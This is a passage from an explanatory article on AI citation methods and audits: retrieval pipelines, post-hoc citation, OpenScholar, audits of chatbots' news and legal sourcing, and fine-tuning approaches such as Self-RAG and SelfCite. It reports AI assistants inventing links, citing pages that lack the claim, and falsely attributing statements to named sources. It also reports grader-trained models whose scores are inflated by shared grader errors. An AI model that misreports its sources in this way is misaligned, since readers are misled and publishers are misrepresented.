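A system that cites from internal knowledge doesn't have to wait for a search engine or process the pages it returns. Huang and colleagues estimate that the retrieval method they tested for comparison needs about 130 times as many input tokens per question.

Active indexing requires more computation during training. For the 7B model, it took 320 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H200 chips, compared with 43 for passive indexing. This is manageable for a small corpus, but developers pretrain leading models on trillions of tokens. At the same ratio, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would need about 70 trillion tokens of practice material. Khalifa and colleagues suggest applying their method only to sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. This would reduce the computation, but the model would be unable to cite what it learned from other sources.

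New documents are a bigger problem, because a model needs further training before it can cite them, while a search engine can find an article soon after it appears. That training can also damage what the model already knows. After Huang and colleagues trained a model on the invented documents with active indexing, its accuracy on a general trivia test fell from 56.0% to 50.5%. Training on the same documents without titles lowered it to 50.8%, so the narrow range of material caused most of the drop, and mixing in other text might reduce the harm.

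An internal citation also gives the reader no text to check. The model produces a title, so the reader has to find the document and then search it for the relevant passage. The model could try to recite the passage, but software would need a copy of the document to confirm the wording.

In *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) have the model state what it remembers as an "internal reference" with a confidence score. In their example, a retrieved document shows that the Treaty on European Union was signed in the Netherlands, and the model adds from memory that the country's capital is Amsterdam, with a confidence of 0.8. The reader can see which part of the answer came from memory and how confident the model was, but has no document to open for that part.

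Huang and colleagues also tested whether internal and external citations could make up for each other's weaknesses. One system used retrieved documents and memory together. Another started with the documents and added memory only if the model judged them insufficient. The table gives the share of correct answers about the invented documents. With poor retrieval, about 80% of the documents came from a weaker, keyword-based search method.

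| System | Good retrieval | Poor retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Retrieved documents only | 62.2% | 19.8% |
| Documents and memory together | 59.2% | 36.1% |
| Documents first, memory if needed | 62.5% | 32.9% |
| Best possible choice between memory and documents | 70.5% | 41.8% |

Huang and colleagues found that the combined systems generally did best across their tests, which also scored citations. In this table, memory helped considerably when retrieval was poor. When retrieval was good, memory added at most 0.3 points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 questions. Memory could have added more, because the model answered 8.3% of the questions correctly from memory but wrongly from the documents. The system that consulted documents first got only 6% of those right, probably because it rarely detected that the documents were inadequate.

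## Retrieval in chatbots and search engines, from 2023

By early 2023 the public could use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in Bing Chat, Perplexity and other search engines that answered questions in prose with numbered links. Fetching pages before writing an answer should make invented sources rare, but the search can still return the wrong page, or the model can misreport what a page says.

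### One question through the pipeline

In a typical system, software cuts each document into passages of a few hundred words before a user asks anything. It then computes an embedding for each passage, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A badly placed cut can separate a finding from its conditions. Suppose a user asks, "Does morvatide prevent deaths from heart failure?" If one passage ends with "deaths fell by 12%" and the next begins "but only among patients under 60", the model may receive only the first. Its citation will then match the passage but misrepresent the article.

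Next, the system turns the question into a query by computing its embedding or picking out keywords. A false assumption in the question carries over into the query. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge decided. The researchers suspect the embeddings matched because the short court order in that case uses the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff is named William Luther.

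The system then ranks the passages by how closely they match the query and gives the model only the top few. A close match may be outdated or secondhand. An old guideline on morvatide, or a reprint of the journal's press release, may match the question as closely as the article does. Magesh and colleagues point out that this is a particular problem in law, where the right source depends on the court and the date as well as the wording.

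The model writes its answer from the question and the retrieved passages. It can add a detail from memory, merge two findings, or report a fall in admissions as a fall in deaths. It also marks which passage supports each sentence, often with a number that software converts into a link. If the number is wrong, the link leads to a real page that lacks the claim. If the model writes out the web address, it can invent one, just as it can invent a reference.

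### Adding citations afterwards

The model in this example cites while it writes. In post-hoc citation, the system drafts the answer and then looks for sources. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind that works on text from any model. It searches the web for evidence on the finished draft, then edits whatever the evidence does not support. Given the draft "Morvatide cut deaths by 12%", it might find the journal article, change "deaths" to "hospital admissions" and attach the link.

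RARR needed only a handful of training examples, a language model and an ordinary search engine. It improved attribution while preserving much more of the original text than earlier editing systems did. Preserving text matters because an editing system could remove every unsupported sentence just by deleting it. However, RARR searches for evidence on the claims in the draft, so if the draft omits morvatide's side effects, the search is unlikely to add them.

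Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four datasets, mostly using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The table gives the scores they highlight for each approach. Each dataset lists the right citations for each item, and coverage is the share of those that appear in the response. Correctness is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that is low if either is low.

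| Dataset | Citing while writing: coverage | Citing while writing: correctness | Post-hoc: coverage | Post-hoc: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (questions answered from short passages) | 37% | 21% | 75% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (questions about long documents) | 65% | 12% | 78% | 12% |
| REASONS (sentences from scientific papers) | 97% | 27% | 99% | 26% |
| FEVER (factual claims to verify) | 27% | 94% | 74% | 75% |

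Only FEVER clearly shows the consistent trade-off that Saxena and colleagues describe, in which post-hoc methods cover more and citing while writing is more precise. On ALCE, the post-hoc method scored twice as high on both measures, and on REASONS the two methods scored nearly the same. The FEVER scores are also hard to interpret. Perfect precision and 27% recall would give a harmonic mean of only 43%, so coverage and recall must measure different things.

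Retrieval made a bigger difference than the timing of the citations. Adding retrieval to a model that cited while writing raised correctness on FEVER from 27% to 77% and coverage on LongBench-Cite from 11% to 58%.

Two library staff also checked samples of the output and found every claim properly backed in 78% of post-hoc responses and 69% of those that cited while writing. They found citations that were invented or pointed outside the dataset in 37% and 41%, respectively. Saxena and colleagues recommend post-hoc citation for high-stakes uses, and citing while writing for strict checks of single claims. Larger models may well cite better as they write, so a test on one small model can't show which method is better for today's chatbots.

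### OpenScholar

The best results for retrieval come from a research assistant that searches scientific papers, described in *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024). The system, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), cites sources as it writes and runs checks afterwards. Ai2 announced in February 2026 that *Nature* had accepted the work (*Now in Nature*, 2026).

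OpenScholar's collection holds 45 million open-access papers, cut into 234 million passages of 250 words, each with the paper's title attached. For each question, the system retrieves the 100 passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It also sends keywords to Semantic Scholar, a catalogue of papers, and runs a web search restricted to academic sites.

This can produce hundreds of passages. Many are unhelpful because the first search compares embeddings computed separately for the question and the passage. A second model, called a reranker, reads the question and each passage together and scores the passage's relevance. The system keeps at most three passages per paper, so one paper cannot fill the input. It also gives extra weight to highly cited papers, which could add to models' existing bias towards famous ones.

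The language model then writes a draft with citations, followed by up to three comments on how to improve it. One comment might be that the draft covers only one kind of experiment. If something is missing, the system searches again, and the model revises the draft. Finally, the system verifies the citations.

To test OpenScholar, its developers collected 2,967 questions from experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine, and 208 long answers that took the experts about an hour each to write. They report that GPT-4o without retrieval fabricated 78–90% of its citations. The version of OpenScholar built on a small model with 8 billion parameters matched the experts' citation accuracy.

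GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and some later models in the *GhostCite* audit invented far fewer references from memory. The gap between OpenScholar and a current model without retrieval could therefore be much smaller.

Comparing GPT-4o with and without OpenScholar is a fairer test of the pipeline. GPT-4o's answers were 12% more correct with OpenScholar than without it. Sixteen scientists also compared the systems' answers with those written by the experts. They preferred GPT-4o's answers to the experts' 70% of the time with OpenScholar and 32% of the time without it. They preferred the small model's answers 51% of the time. These comparisons measure the quality of the whole answer, though, not just its citations.

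The collection also has gaps. The web search supplies only the abstract for papers that are not open access, so the system can't check a claim that appears only in the full text. The researchers ran their tests on an older version of the collection, which covered papers up to January 2023. Ai2 has since built successors, including DR Tulu, a research agent that searches in many steps.

### Audits of commercial products

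Commercial products have done worse in independent tests. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had 34 people check whether cited pages supported the answers of four search engines. The questions ranged from old Google searches to essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam. Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools by hand, using questions they had registered in advance so that they could not select ones that made the tools look bad.

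*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SourceCheckup, which writes medical questions and automatically checks each statement in the answers against its sources. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded answers to 30 questions about the news.

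| Audit | Products and date | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, February–March 2023 | 1,450 queries per engine | 51.5% of sentences fully supported; 74.5% of citations supported their sentence |
| Magesh and colleagues | Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, 2024 | 202 questions | 17–33% of answers false or wrongly sourced, depending on the tool |
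| Columbia Journalism Review | Eight tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok 3, February 2025 | 1,600 queries about 200 articles | More than 60% answered incorrectly |
| Wu and colleagues | Seven models, published April 2025 | 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources | GPT-4o with web search: about 30% of statements unsupported |
| BBC/EBU | Free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, May–June 2025 | 2,709 answers | Significant sourcing problems in 31% |

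These figures do not show whether citations have improved, because each audit measured something different. The Tow Center tested whether a tool could identify an article, which is only weak evidence of whether the tool's citations support its claims. The broadcasters counted an answer with no source as a sourcing problem. Developers have also replaced most of the models behind these products.

When the BBC repeated its own earlier test, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. Gizmodo's *AI Assistants Get News Wrong 45% of the Time, Study Finds* notes that Copilot's sourcing improved most and Gemini's did not improve. The broadcasters do not seem to have published a newer round. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still using the 2025 figures in July 2026.

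A tool can also have a low error rate and still not be very useful. The legal research tool Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a library of guides written by lawyers, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the legal questions, so it had fewer chances to cite a source wrongly. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately. Westlaw's tool also hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two.

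Most of the news tools had the opposite fault and rarely declined to answer. In the Tow Center test, ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined. Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, so a refusal would often have been right. But the test used excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the cheaper versions, but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

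### Invented links

The clearest evidence that retrieval removes invented web addresses comes from an early version of the medical audit, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024). Models without web access gave valid addresses only 40–70% of the time, while GPT-4 with a search engine invented none.

Other products with live search have done much worse. In the Tow Center test, more than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken links, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. Even when Grok identified the right article, it often gave a false URL. The model may have written the URL from memory rather than copying it from the search results, but the researchers could not see how the product worked.

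Broadcasters also found invented links in answers from Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT. Some pointed to the broadcasters' own websites, and Norway's NRK worried that readers would think it had removed stories on controversial subjects without explanation.

Gemini often gave no link. In the broadcasters' study, 42% of its answers had no direct source, and 54% made a false or uncheckable statement about where the information came from. No other assistant made such statements in more than 4% of its answers. When Canada's CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini attributed its explanation to CBC News, but none of its five links led there. The wording of the questions may have encouraged this, according to the study, because each one began with an instruction such as "Use CBC News sources where possible". Gemini's sourcing failure rate was 72%, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for Copilot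 and Perplexity, but for this reason it may be lower in ordinary use.

Newer models with search still invent references under some conditions. Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, tested ChatGPT-5 with web search on four cardiology topics between August 2025 and January 2026. Typically, 90% of the articles it returned were relevant, a higher share than for PubMed, a medical database, or for three specialised AI tools. However, ChatGPT-5 invented references when asked for long lists on emerging topics. This may be because the search found fewer suitable papers than requested and the model made up the rest.

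### Real pages that lack the claim

Systems that use retrieval can still cite real pages that cover the right subject but do not support the sentence. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a search engine credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system. It cited a NASA page that reports only that researchers had used the telescope for the first time to confirm such a planet.

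Such errors are hard for readers to notice. Liu and colleagues found that the engines whose answers raters found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. The correlation was −0.96, but across only four engines. The researchers think this is because some engines copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited, which made their citations accurate but their answers less useful.

In the medical audit, about 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. The unsupported statements must have clustered in some of the answers, because if they had been spread at random, only about a third of answers with three statements would have been fully supported, and even fewer longer ones. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* gives almost the same figures for the older GPT-4 with search, so the newer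 model made little visible difference. GPT-5.4 still produced unsupported statements when Onweller and colleagues tested it in 2026.

Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is false or if it is "misgrounded", meaning that it is correct but its cited source does not support it. LexisNexis, which makes Lexis+ AI, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", but the researchers show that this could be true only in the much narrower sense that the links lead to real documents. A tool could meet that standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question, whether or not the case was relevant.

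The broadcasters found several cases in which chatbots attributed claims to sources that did not support them. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave a detailed answer, but many of its figures were in neither of the cited sources. Perplexity told Germany's ARD that the broadcaster's news programme had described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian, but the cited report did not do so. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's website, which is not evidence either way, but concluded that, according to the site, he had not.

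Links that an answer does not use can make it look better researched than it is. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called them "ceremonial citations". In an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The others included a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak.

### Copies of the original

A search engine can find a reprint as easily as the original. In the Tow Center test, Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of *Texas Tribune* articles in three of ten cases, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, and gave no link for it, although the newspaper's owner has a licensing agreement with OpenAI.

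Chatbots may cite copies of articles more often when publishers block AI crawlers. *USA Today* blocks ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT still used one of the newspaper's articles in an answer, citing a copy republished by Yahoo News.

An exact copy of a source supports a claim as well as the original does, so citing the copy will pass a test of whether the cited source supports the claim. But the original publisher loses the credit and the visit, and the copy may lack later corrections.

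When a chatbot cites a page that summarises other sources, readers have more steps to follow to reach the original. In one answer about Musk, Gemini relied on a Wikipedia page that attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and referred to an article in *Le Monde* that only subscribers could read. Radio-Canada counted 108 citations in ChatGPT's answers to its questions and found that 58% were to Wikipedia. Radio-Canada and other Canadian media organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which may explain why ChatGPT cited so little of their work.

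### Outdated pages

A model with search can find information published after its training, but the search may also return pages that are no longer correct. The broadcasters found that the assistants did worst on stories that were still changing. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 47% of answers about the death toll of the 2025 Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup.

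The fact-checking charity Full Fact found similar errors in 2026 after asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it reports that the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, missed a change in policy, or applied rules from one part of the UK to the whole country. These errors could have come from old pages or from what the models had learned in training.

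In law, an outdated source can be harder to recognise. Magesh and colleagues describe an answer in which Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a decision the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* instead of *Casey*. *Reynolds* is a real decision that describes the test, and no court has overturned it. The tool displayed a symbol beside *Reynolds* to show that it was still good law.

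The researchers had tried this question before the main experiment, so it does not count towards their error rates. Of their 202 questions, 70 were about overruled cases, new developments or differences between courts, so the rates may be higher than they would be for routine legal questions.

To catch the mistake, the system would have to identify *Casey* as the source of the rule, then check whether *Casey* has been overruled. Checking whether *Reynolds* exists, or whether it describes the test, would not reveal the mistake. Removing overruled cases from the search results would not reveal it either, because *Reynolds* would remain.

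## Fine-tuning models to cite retrieved passages, from 2023

Retrieval can put the right page in a model's input, but the model still has to use and cite it. Small open models, which researchers can retrain themselves, were bad at this. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama-2-7B five retrieved passages with each question, along with two example answers. On ALCE's ambiguous factual questions, the model's citations fully supported only 14% of its sentences, compared with 75% for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5).

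WebGPT and GopherCite were trained to cite sources using thousands of human judgments. Later fine-tuning methods mostly get these judgments from another model or from the model being trained. This is much cheaper, but the quality of the judgments limits how well the training can work.

### Bad answers and bad citations

Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, distinguish two faults that citation scores usually mix. In a response failure, the answer is wrong and no combination of the documents supports it, so no citation could be right. In a citation failure, the answer is good but the cited documents do not fully support it.

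Their example is a question about when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document gives the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. The answer "1960" is a response failure. The answer "28 March 2004" is a citation failure if it leaves out the document about the capital, because a reader could not confirm from the citations that the coup was in the capital.

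Buchmann and Gurevych isolated citation failure by counting only the questions that a model answered correctly. They compared its citations with a known list of the necessary documents, so they needed no judge model. When one document was enough, every model with at least 3 billion parameters cited it more than 95% of the time. On questions that required two to four Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.2 cited 87% of the necessary passages and Llama-3.3-70B only 49%. The models tended to cite too few documents. The comparison between models is a little rough because each was scored on a different set of questions, and the stronger models' sets probably included harder ones.

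Training that changes only the citations can repair a citation failure. To repair a response failure, it has to change what the model writes.

### Imitating filtered examples

In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 to grade its own output as it writes. They added "reflection tokens" to its vocabulary, which the model uses to record whether it should search, whether a retrieved passage is relevant, whether the passage supports the sentence (fully, partially or not at all), and how useful the answer is on a scale of 1 to 5.

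GPT-4 supplied the first labels, between 4,000 and 20,000 for each kind of judgment. A separate critic model learned to imitate them and agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most kinds of judgment. The critic then added reflection tokens to 150,000 pairs of instructions and answers, along with retrieved passages where it predicted they would help. The final model learned from this text by ordinary next-token prediction, so it can produce the reflection tokens itself, without the critic.

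When Self-RAG searches, it writes a candidate sentence from each passage separately. It ranks the candidates by adding the probability of the sentence to the probabilities it gives the best grades:

score = P(sentence) + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness

Suppose the model writes "Morvatide cut hospital admissions by 12%" from the journal article, with grades of 0.9 for relevance, 0.9 for support and 0.6 for usefulness. From a newspaper story that also covers admissions, it writes "Morvatide cut deaths by 12%", with grades of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. If usefulness counts half as much as the other grades, and leaving aside the probabilities of the sentences, the first scores 2.1 and the second 1.5, so the model keeps the first. An operator can raise the weight on support without retraining the model. In tests, raising it improved citation precision but made the answers less fluent.

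On ALCE's ambiguous questions, the 13-billion-parameter version of Self-RAG had a citation precision of 70.3% and a recall of 71.3%, against 65.1% and 76.6% for ChatGPT with the same passages. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on the same answers, but without passages or reflection tokens, had a precision of only 5.0%, so training on the answers alone does not explain the gain. Self-RAG's answers were less complete than ChatGPT's, with 31.7% of the expected facts compared with 40.7%. Self-RAG also bases each candidate sentence on a single passage, which suits it poorly to questions that need two, such as the one about Kinshasa.

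In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) wanted models to cite individual sentences in documents of up to 128,000 tokens. They built their training examples in four steps, using Zhipu AI's GLM-4 model.

1. GLM-4 reads a document, then writes a question about it and an answer.
2. Software uses each sentence of the answer to find related chunks of the document, each 128 tokens long. GLM-4 marks which chunks support which statements.
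3. GLM-4 reads each cited chunk with its neighbours and picks out the sentences that matter, such as sentences 6 to 8, or reports that there are none.
4. Software discards the example if fewer than 20% of the statements have a citation.

The last step filters out answers that GLM-4 may have written from memory. An answer can still pass with most of its statements uncited, but on a test of 50 real user queries, a model trained on the filtered data had a citation precision of 78.1%, compared with 71.2% without the filter.

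Training on the 44,600 remaining examples improved small models a great deal. The main measure was citation F1, the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall, with GPT-4o as the judge. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.0, while GPT-4o scored 65.6 when prompted to cite in the same way. The small model's citations averaged 85 tokens, compared with 220 for GPT-4o, so a reader would have less text to check.

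Zhang and colleagues had people check 1,064 statements to see whether GPT-4o's scores could be trusted. People gave higher scores than GPT-4o did, but ranked the three models they checked in the same order. The fine-tuned Llama scored 82.6, above the 60.2 of GLM-4, the model that generated its training data. This may be because GLM-4 generated the data in several small steps, with the help of search software, but completed this test in one pass.

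Learning to cite also seems to have improved the answers. The fine-tuned Llama scored 71.7 for correctness, compared with 67.6 for a version trained on the same questions and answers without the citations. Zhang and colleagues compared some responses by hand and suggest that the citation numbers help a model keep track of which parts of a document it has covered. The version trained without citations relied more on the beginning of the document.

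### Rewards for support

Training a model only to imitate examples gives it no feedback on which of its own citations are bad. Huang and colleagues therefore used ALCE's scoring rules as rewards. They first trained Llama-2-7B to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers, because without this step it cited too rarely for the rewards to help much. An entailment model then graded its answers.

The model gains 0.2 points for each expected fact in its answer, each sentence that the cited passages support, and each relevant citation. It loses 0.2 points for each missing fact, unsupported sentence, or irrelevant citation.

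In the four-sentence answer about morvatide that illustrated ALCE's scores, three sentences had full support, which earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points. Four of the answer's six citations were precise, which earns 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If it contained both of two expected facts, it would earn another 0.4, for a total of 1.2. From a single reward of 1.2 at the end, the model could learn only that the answer was fairly good. Huang and colleagues instead attach each reward to the place that earned it, so the penalty for citing the passage about the drug's price falls on that citation's closing bracket.

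They used the rewards in two ways. In rejection sampling, the model wrote several possible continuations after each sentence, software kept the ones with the highest rewards, and the model then learned to imitate the best complete answer. In reinforcement learning, they used the rewards to adjust the model directly. Rejection sampling alone generally worked better than reinforcement learning alone, and combining them worked best. The table gives citation recall and precision.

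| Model | Ambiguous factual questions | ELI5 questions | Questions that call for a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, prompted | 74.7% / 71.0% | 50.9% / 47.6% | 17.7% / 20.6% |
| Llama-2-7B after imitating ChatGPT | 74.8% / 68.0% | 49.7% / 45.7% | 18.7% / 18.9% |
| With one reward per answer | 74.9% / 69.4% | 55.6% / 50.6% | 16.8% / 18.1% |
| With separate rewards | 77.8% / 76.3% | 60.9% / 60.2% | 19.5% / 20.0% |

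The separate rewards helped most on the ELI5 questions and hardly at all on lists. Both kinds of reward were necessary. With only the correctness reward, the model wrote longer answers to capture more of the expected facts, and its citation recall on the ambiguous questions fell to 50%. With only the citation rewards, it cited better on two of the three question sets but left out more facts.

Huang and colleagues also read 30 responses from the final model to see which errors remained. Their percentages imply that they found 19 errors. In 12 of these, the model misread a passage or combined several passages wrongly. In six it cited irrelevant passages, and in one it took a fact from one passage but cited another. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the model had mostly learned to give the right citation number, and that most remaining errors were in what it said about the passages.

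Aly, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models*, started with four cited answers per dataset. They had a model write many answers to new questions and used software to swap some of the citations for variety. A small grader called AlignScore then filtered out answers whose citations or facts weren't good enough. They trained the model on the remaining answers, then had it write a new batch for the next round.

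The method also measures how much each word contributes to the grader's verdict on support, and gives the important words, along with the citation markers, more weight in training. In the sentence "Galen was played by Wright King", for example, "Wright" and "King" affect the verdict far more than "was".

On the ambiguous questions, the citation F1 of MistralOrca-7B, another small open model, rose from 55.6 with prompting to 81.5 with the full method. Fine-tuning on the four examples alone reached 62.6. Human ratings of 90 answers from each fine-tuned model confirmed the improvement, with an F1 of 91.5 for the full method and 72.7 for fine-tuning on the four examples.

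### The grader's mistakes

A model that trains on a grader's verdicts also learns the grader's mistakes. Suppose a model writes 100 sentences, of which 60 have support. The grader accepts those 60, but also accepts 10 of the others because their numbers match the source's. For example, a source might report a 12% fall in admissions where the sentence reports a 12% fall in deaths. If the model trains on the 70 accepted sentences, one in seven of its training examples is unsupported. If it then makes the same mistakes at the same rate, the same grader will score it at 100%, although only 86% of its sentences have support.

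Aly and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained with four different graders. They first tested how well each grader could tell supported claims from unsupported ones on a separate benchmark, where guessing would score 50. TRUE is the entailment model that computes ALCE's scores.

| Grader used in training | Grader's score on the separate benchmark | Citation F1 of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
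| A grader based on DeBERTa | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| TRUE | 82.7 | 81.9 |
| AlignScore | 84.8 | 74.0 |
| A newer grader based on T5 | 87.8 | 77.7 |

Among the other three graders, better graders produced better models. Based on that pattern, the model trained with TRUE should have had an F1 of about 73, but it scored 81.9. Most of the extra points probably come from mistakes shared by the training and the test. Aly and colleagues avoided this problem by using AlignScore for their main results.

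Huang and colleagues used the same grader, TRUE, for both training rewards and tests, so the gains they report may be overstated. The advantage of separate rewards over a single reward is more credible, because both versions were trained with TRUE.

### Rewards from the model's own probabilities

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use no outside grader. They reason that if a model based a statement on certain sentences, it should assign the statement a lower probability when those sentences are removed, and about the same probability when only those sentences are kept.

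Let *r* be the statement, C the whole document and E the cited sentences. The first part of the reward is the fall in the log-probability of the statement when the cited sentences are removed:

drop = log P(r | C) − log P(r | C without E)

The second part measures how well the log-probability holds up when only the cited sentences remain:

hold = log P(r | E) − log P(r | C)

When the two are added, log P(r | C) cancels out:

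reward = log P(r | E) − log P(r | C without E)

Suppose a model with the whole morvatide article in its input assigns a probability of 0.20 to the sentence "Morvatide cut hospital admissions by 12%". (Real probabilities for whole sentences are usually much smaller.) The table uses natural logarithms to compare four possible citations.

| Cited text | Probability without it | Probability with only it | Drop | Hold | Reward |
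|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence with the result | 0.01 | 0.15 | 3.00 | −0.29 | 2.71 |
| A sentence about the drug's price | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Both sentences | 0.01 | 0.18 | 3.00 | −0.11 | 2.89 |
| The whole article | 0.005 | 0.20 | 3.69 | 0.00 | 3.69 |

The reward clearly separates the right sentence from the wrong one, but it barely penalises extra sentences. In this example it is highest for citing the entire article, which would be useless to a reader. Chuang and colleagues therefore exclude any citation of more than 384 tokens, unless it is a single sentence.

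They started from the Llama model that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned. The model proposed ten citations for each statement, and software kept the one with the highest reward. This method left the answer unchanged, so it could repair only citation failures. It raised citation F1 on the LongCite benchmark from 73.8 to 77.5.

To avoid needing ten attempts, the researchers then used 2,000 documents and questions to train the model to prefer the improved citations to its original ones. This raised F1 to 77.9 with a single attempt. With ten attempts, the trained model reached 79.1, a gain of 5.3 points. GPT-4o graded the results but had no part in the training, so these scores are less likely to reflect mistakes learned from the grader.

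The bias toward long citations returned during training. The improved citations were slightly longer than the originals, so the model could learn simply to cite more. To prevent this, the researchers added random nearby sentences to the shorter originals. F1 on one set of questions rose from 64.1 to 71.5 with this correction, but fell to 60.5 without it. Training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 gave an F1 of only 64.4 on the same questions, and the average citation grew from 106 tokens to 195.

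The method can also start without citations written by humans or GPT. Chuang and colleagues started from examples that the model generated by deleting parts of documents and observing the effect. The method then raised F1 from 65.7 to 71.5, still below the 73.8 that the LongCite data gave without the method.

The reward also has limits. If the model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, deleting a document containing that fact will barely change the probability of the statement, so the reward will give little guidance. The reward also measures which text the model relied on, and that text may not support the statement. If the model misreads "admissions" as "deaths", the misread sentence still makes the false claim likely, so the reward will favour citing it.

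### Markers that carry the document's content

Models may also confuse citations because a marker such as "[3]" has no meaning of its own and refers to different documents in different conversations. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the marker's usual internal representation with the average of the representations of all the words in the cited document. The marker for the morvatide article then carries information about heart failure and hospital admissions.

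At each step, a small classifier predicts whether the next token should be a word or a citation. For a citation, the model compares its current internal state with its average internal state for each document and picks the closest match. It can choose only from the documents it has received, so it can't produce "[7]" when it has received five. Training also encourages the model to attend to the citation markers it has just written, so that the cited document influences the words that follow.

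On ALCE, this improved citation F1 by an average of 5.8% and answer correctness by 17.4% over Front, an earlier fine-tuning method. The larger gain in correctness suggests that the markers do more than prevent mixed-up numbers, which caused only one of the 19 errors that Huang and colleagues found. But averaging over a whole document loses detail, so two articles about morvatide, one on admissions and one on deaths, might have similar averages.

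Citation failures may also be fixable without retraining the model. Buchmann and Gurevych combined a model's own citations with scores from search software and with the model's attention values, which indicate how strongly it drew on each part of its input. This improved citations by at least 5% on average compared with the models alone.

### When the passages lack the answer

If no retrieved passage answers the question, the best response is usually to say so. The rewards that Huang and colleagues used discourage this. Suppose the expected answer is one fact that none of the passages contains. The reply "The documents do not answer this" loses 0.2 for the missing fact and 0.2 for being an unsupported sentence, scoring −0.4. A correct answer from memory with an irrelevant citation scores −0.2, and an accurate, well-cited sentence that does not answer the question scores +0.2. In some of the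 errors that remained after training, the model answered from memory and cited passages unrelated to the answer.

By contrast, Aly and colleagues' model kept to the passages even when they were poor, so its citations stayed accurate but its answers became less useful. On ELI5 questions, where the search was weak, people rated its answers 3.3 out of 5 for informativeness, compared with 4.1 for the model with simple fine-tuning.

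Aly and colleagues also had models decline to write a person's biography if no retrieved passage had that person's name as its title. This rule raised the factual accuracy score of the model with full citation training from 83.4 to 88.9, and that of the model with simple fine-tuning from 78.7 to 86.1. Adding the rule to the simply fine-tuned model therefore improved accuracy more than full citation training did. But the rule only works when the right page has a predictable title. The researchers left it to future work to train a model to recognise inadequate passages itself.

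Self-RAG comes closer to a learned refusal. Its reflection tokens include "irrelevant" and "no support", and an operator can set the software to discard any sentence with either label. As with GopherCite, the operator still decides how cautious to be.

### Finding the paper an author cited

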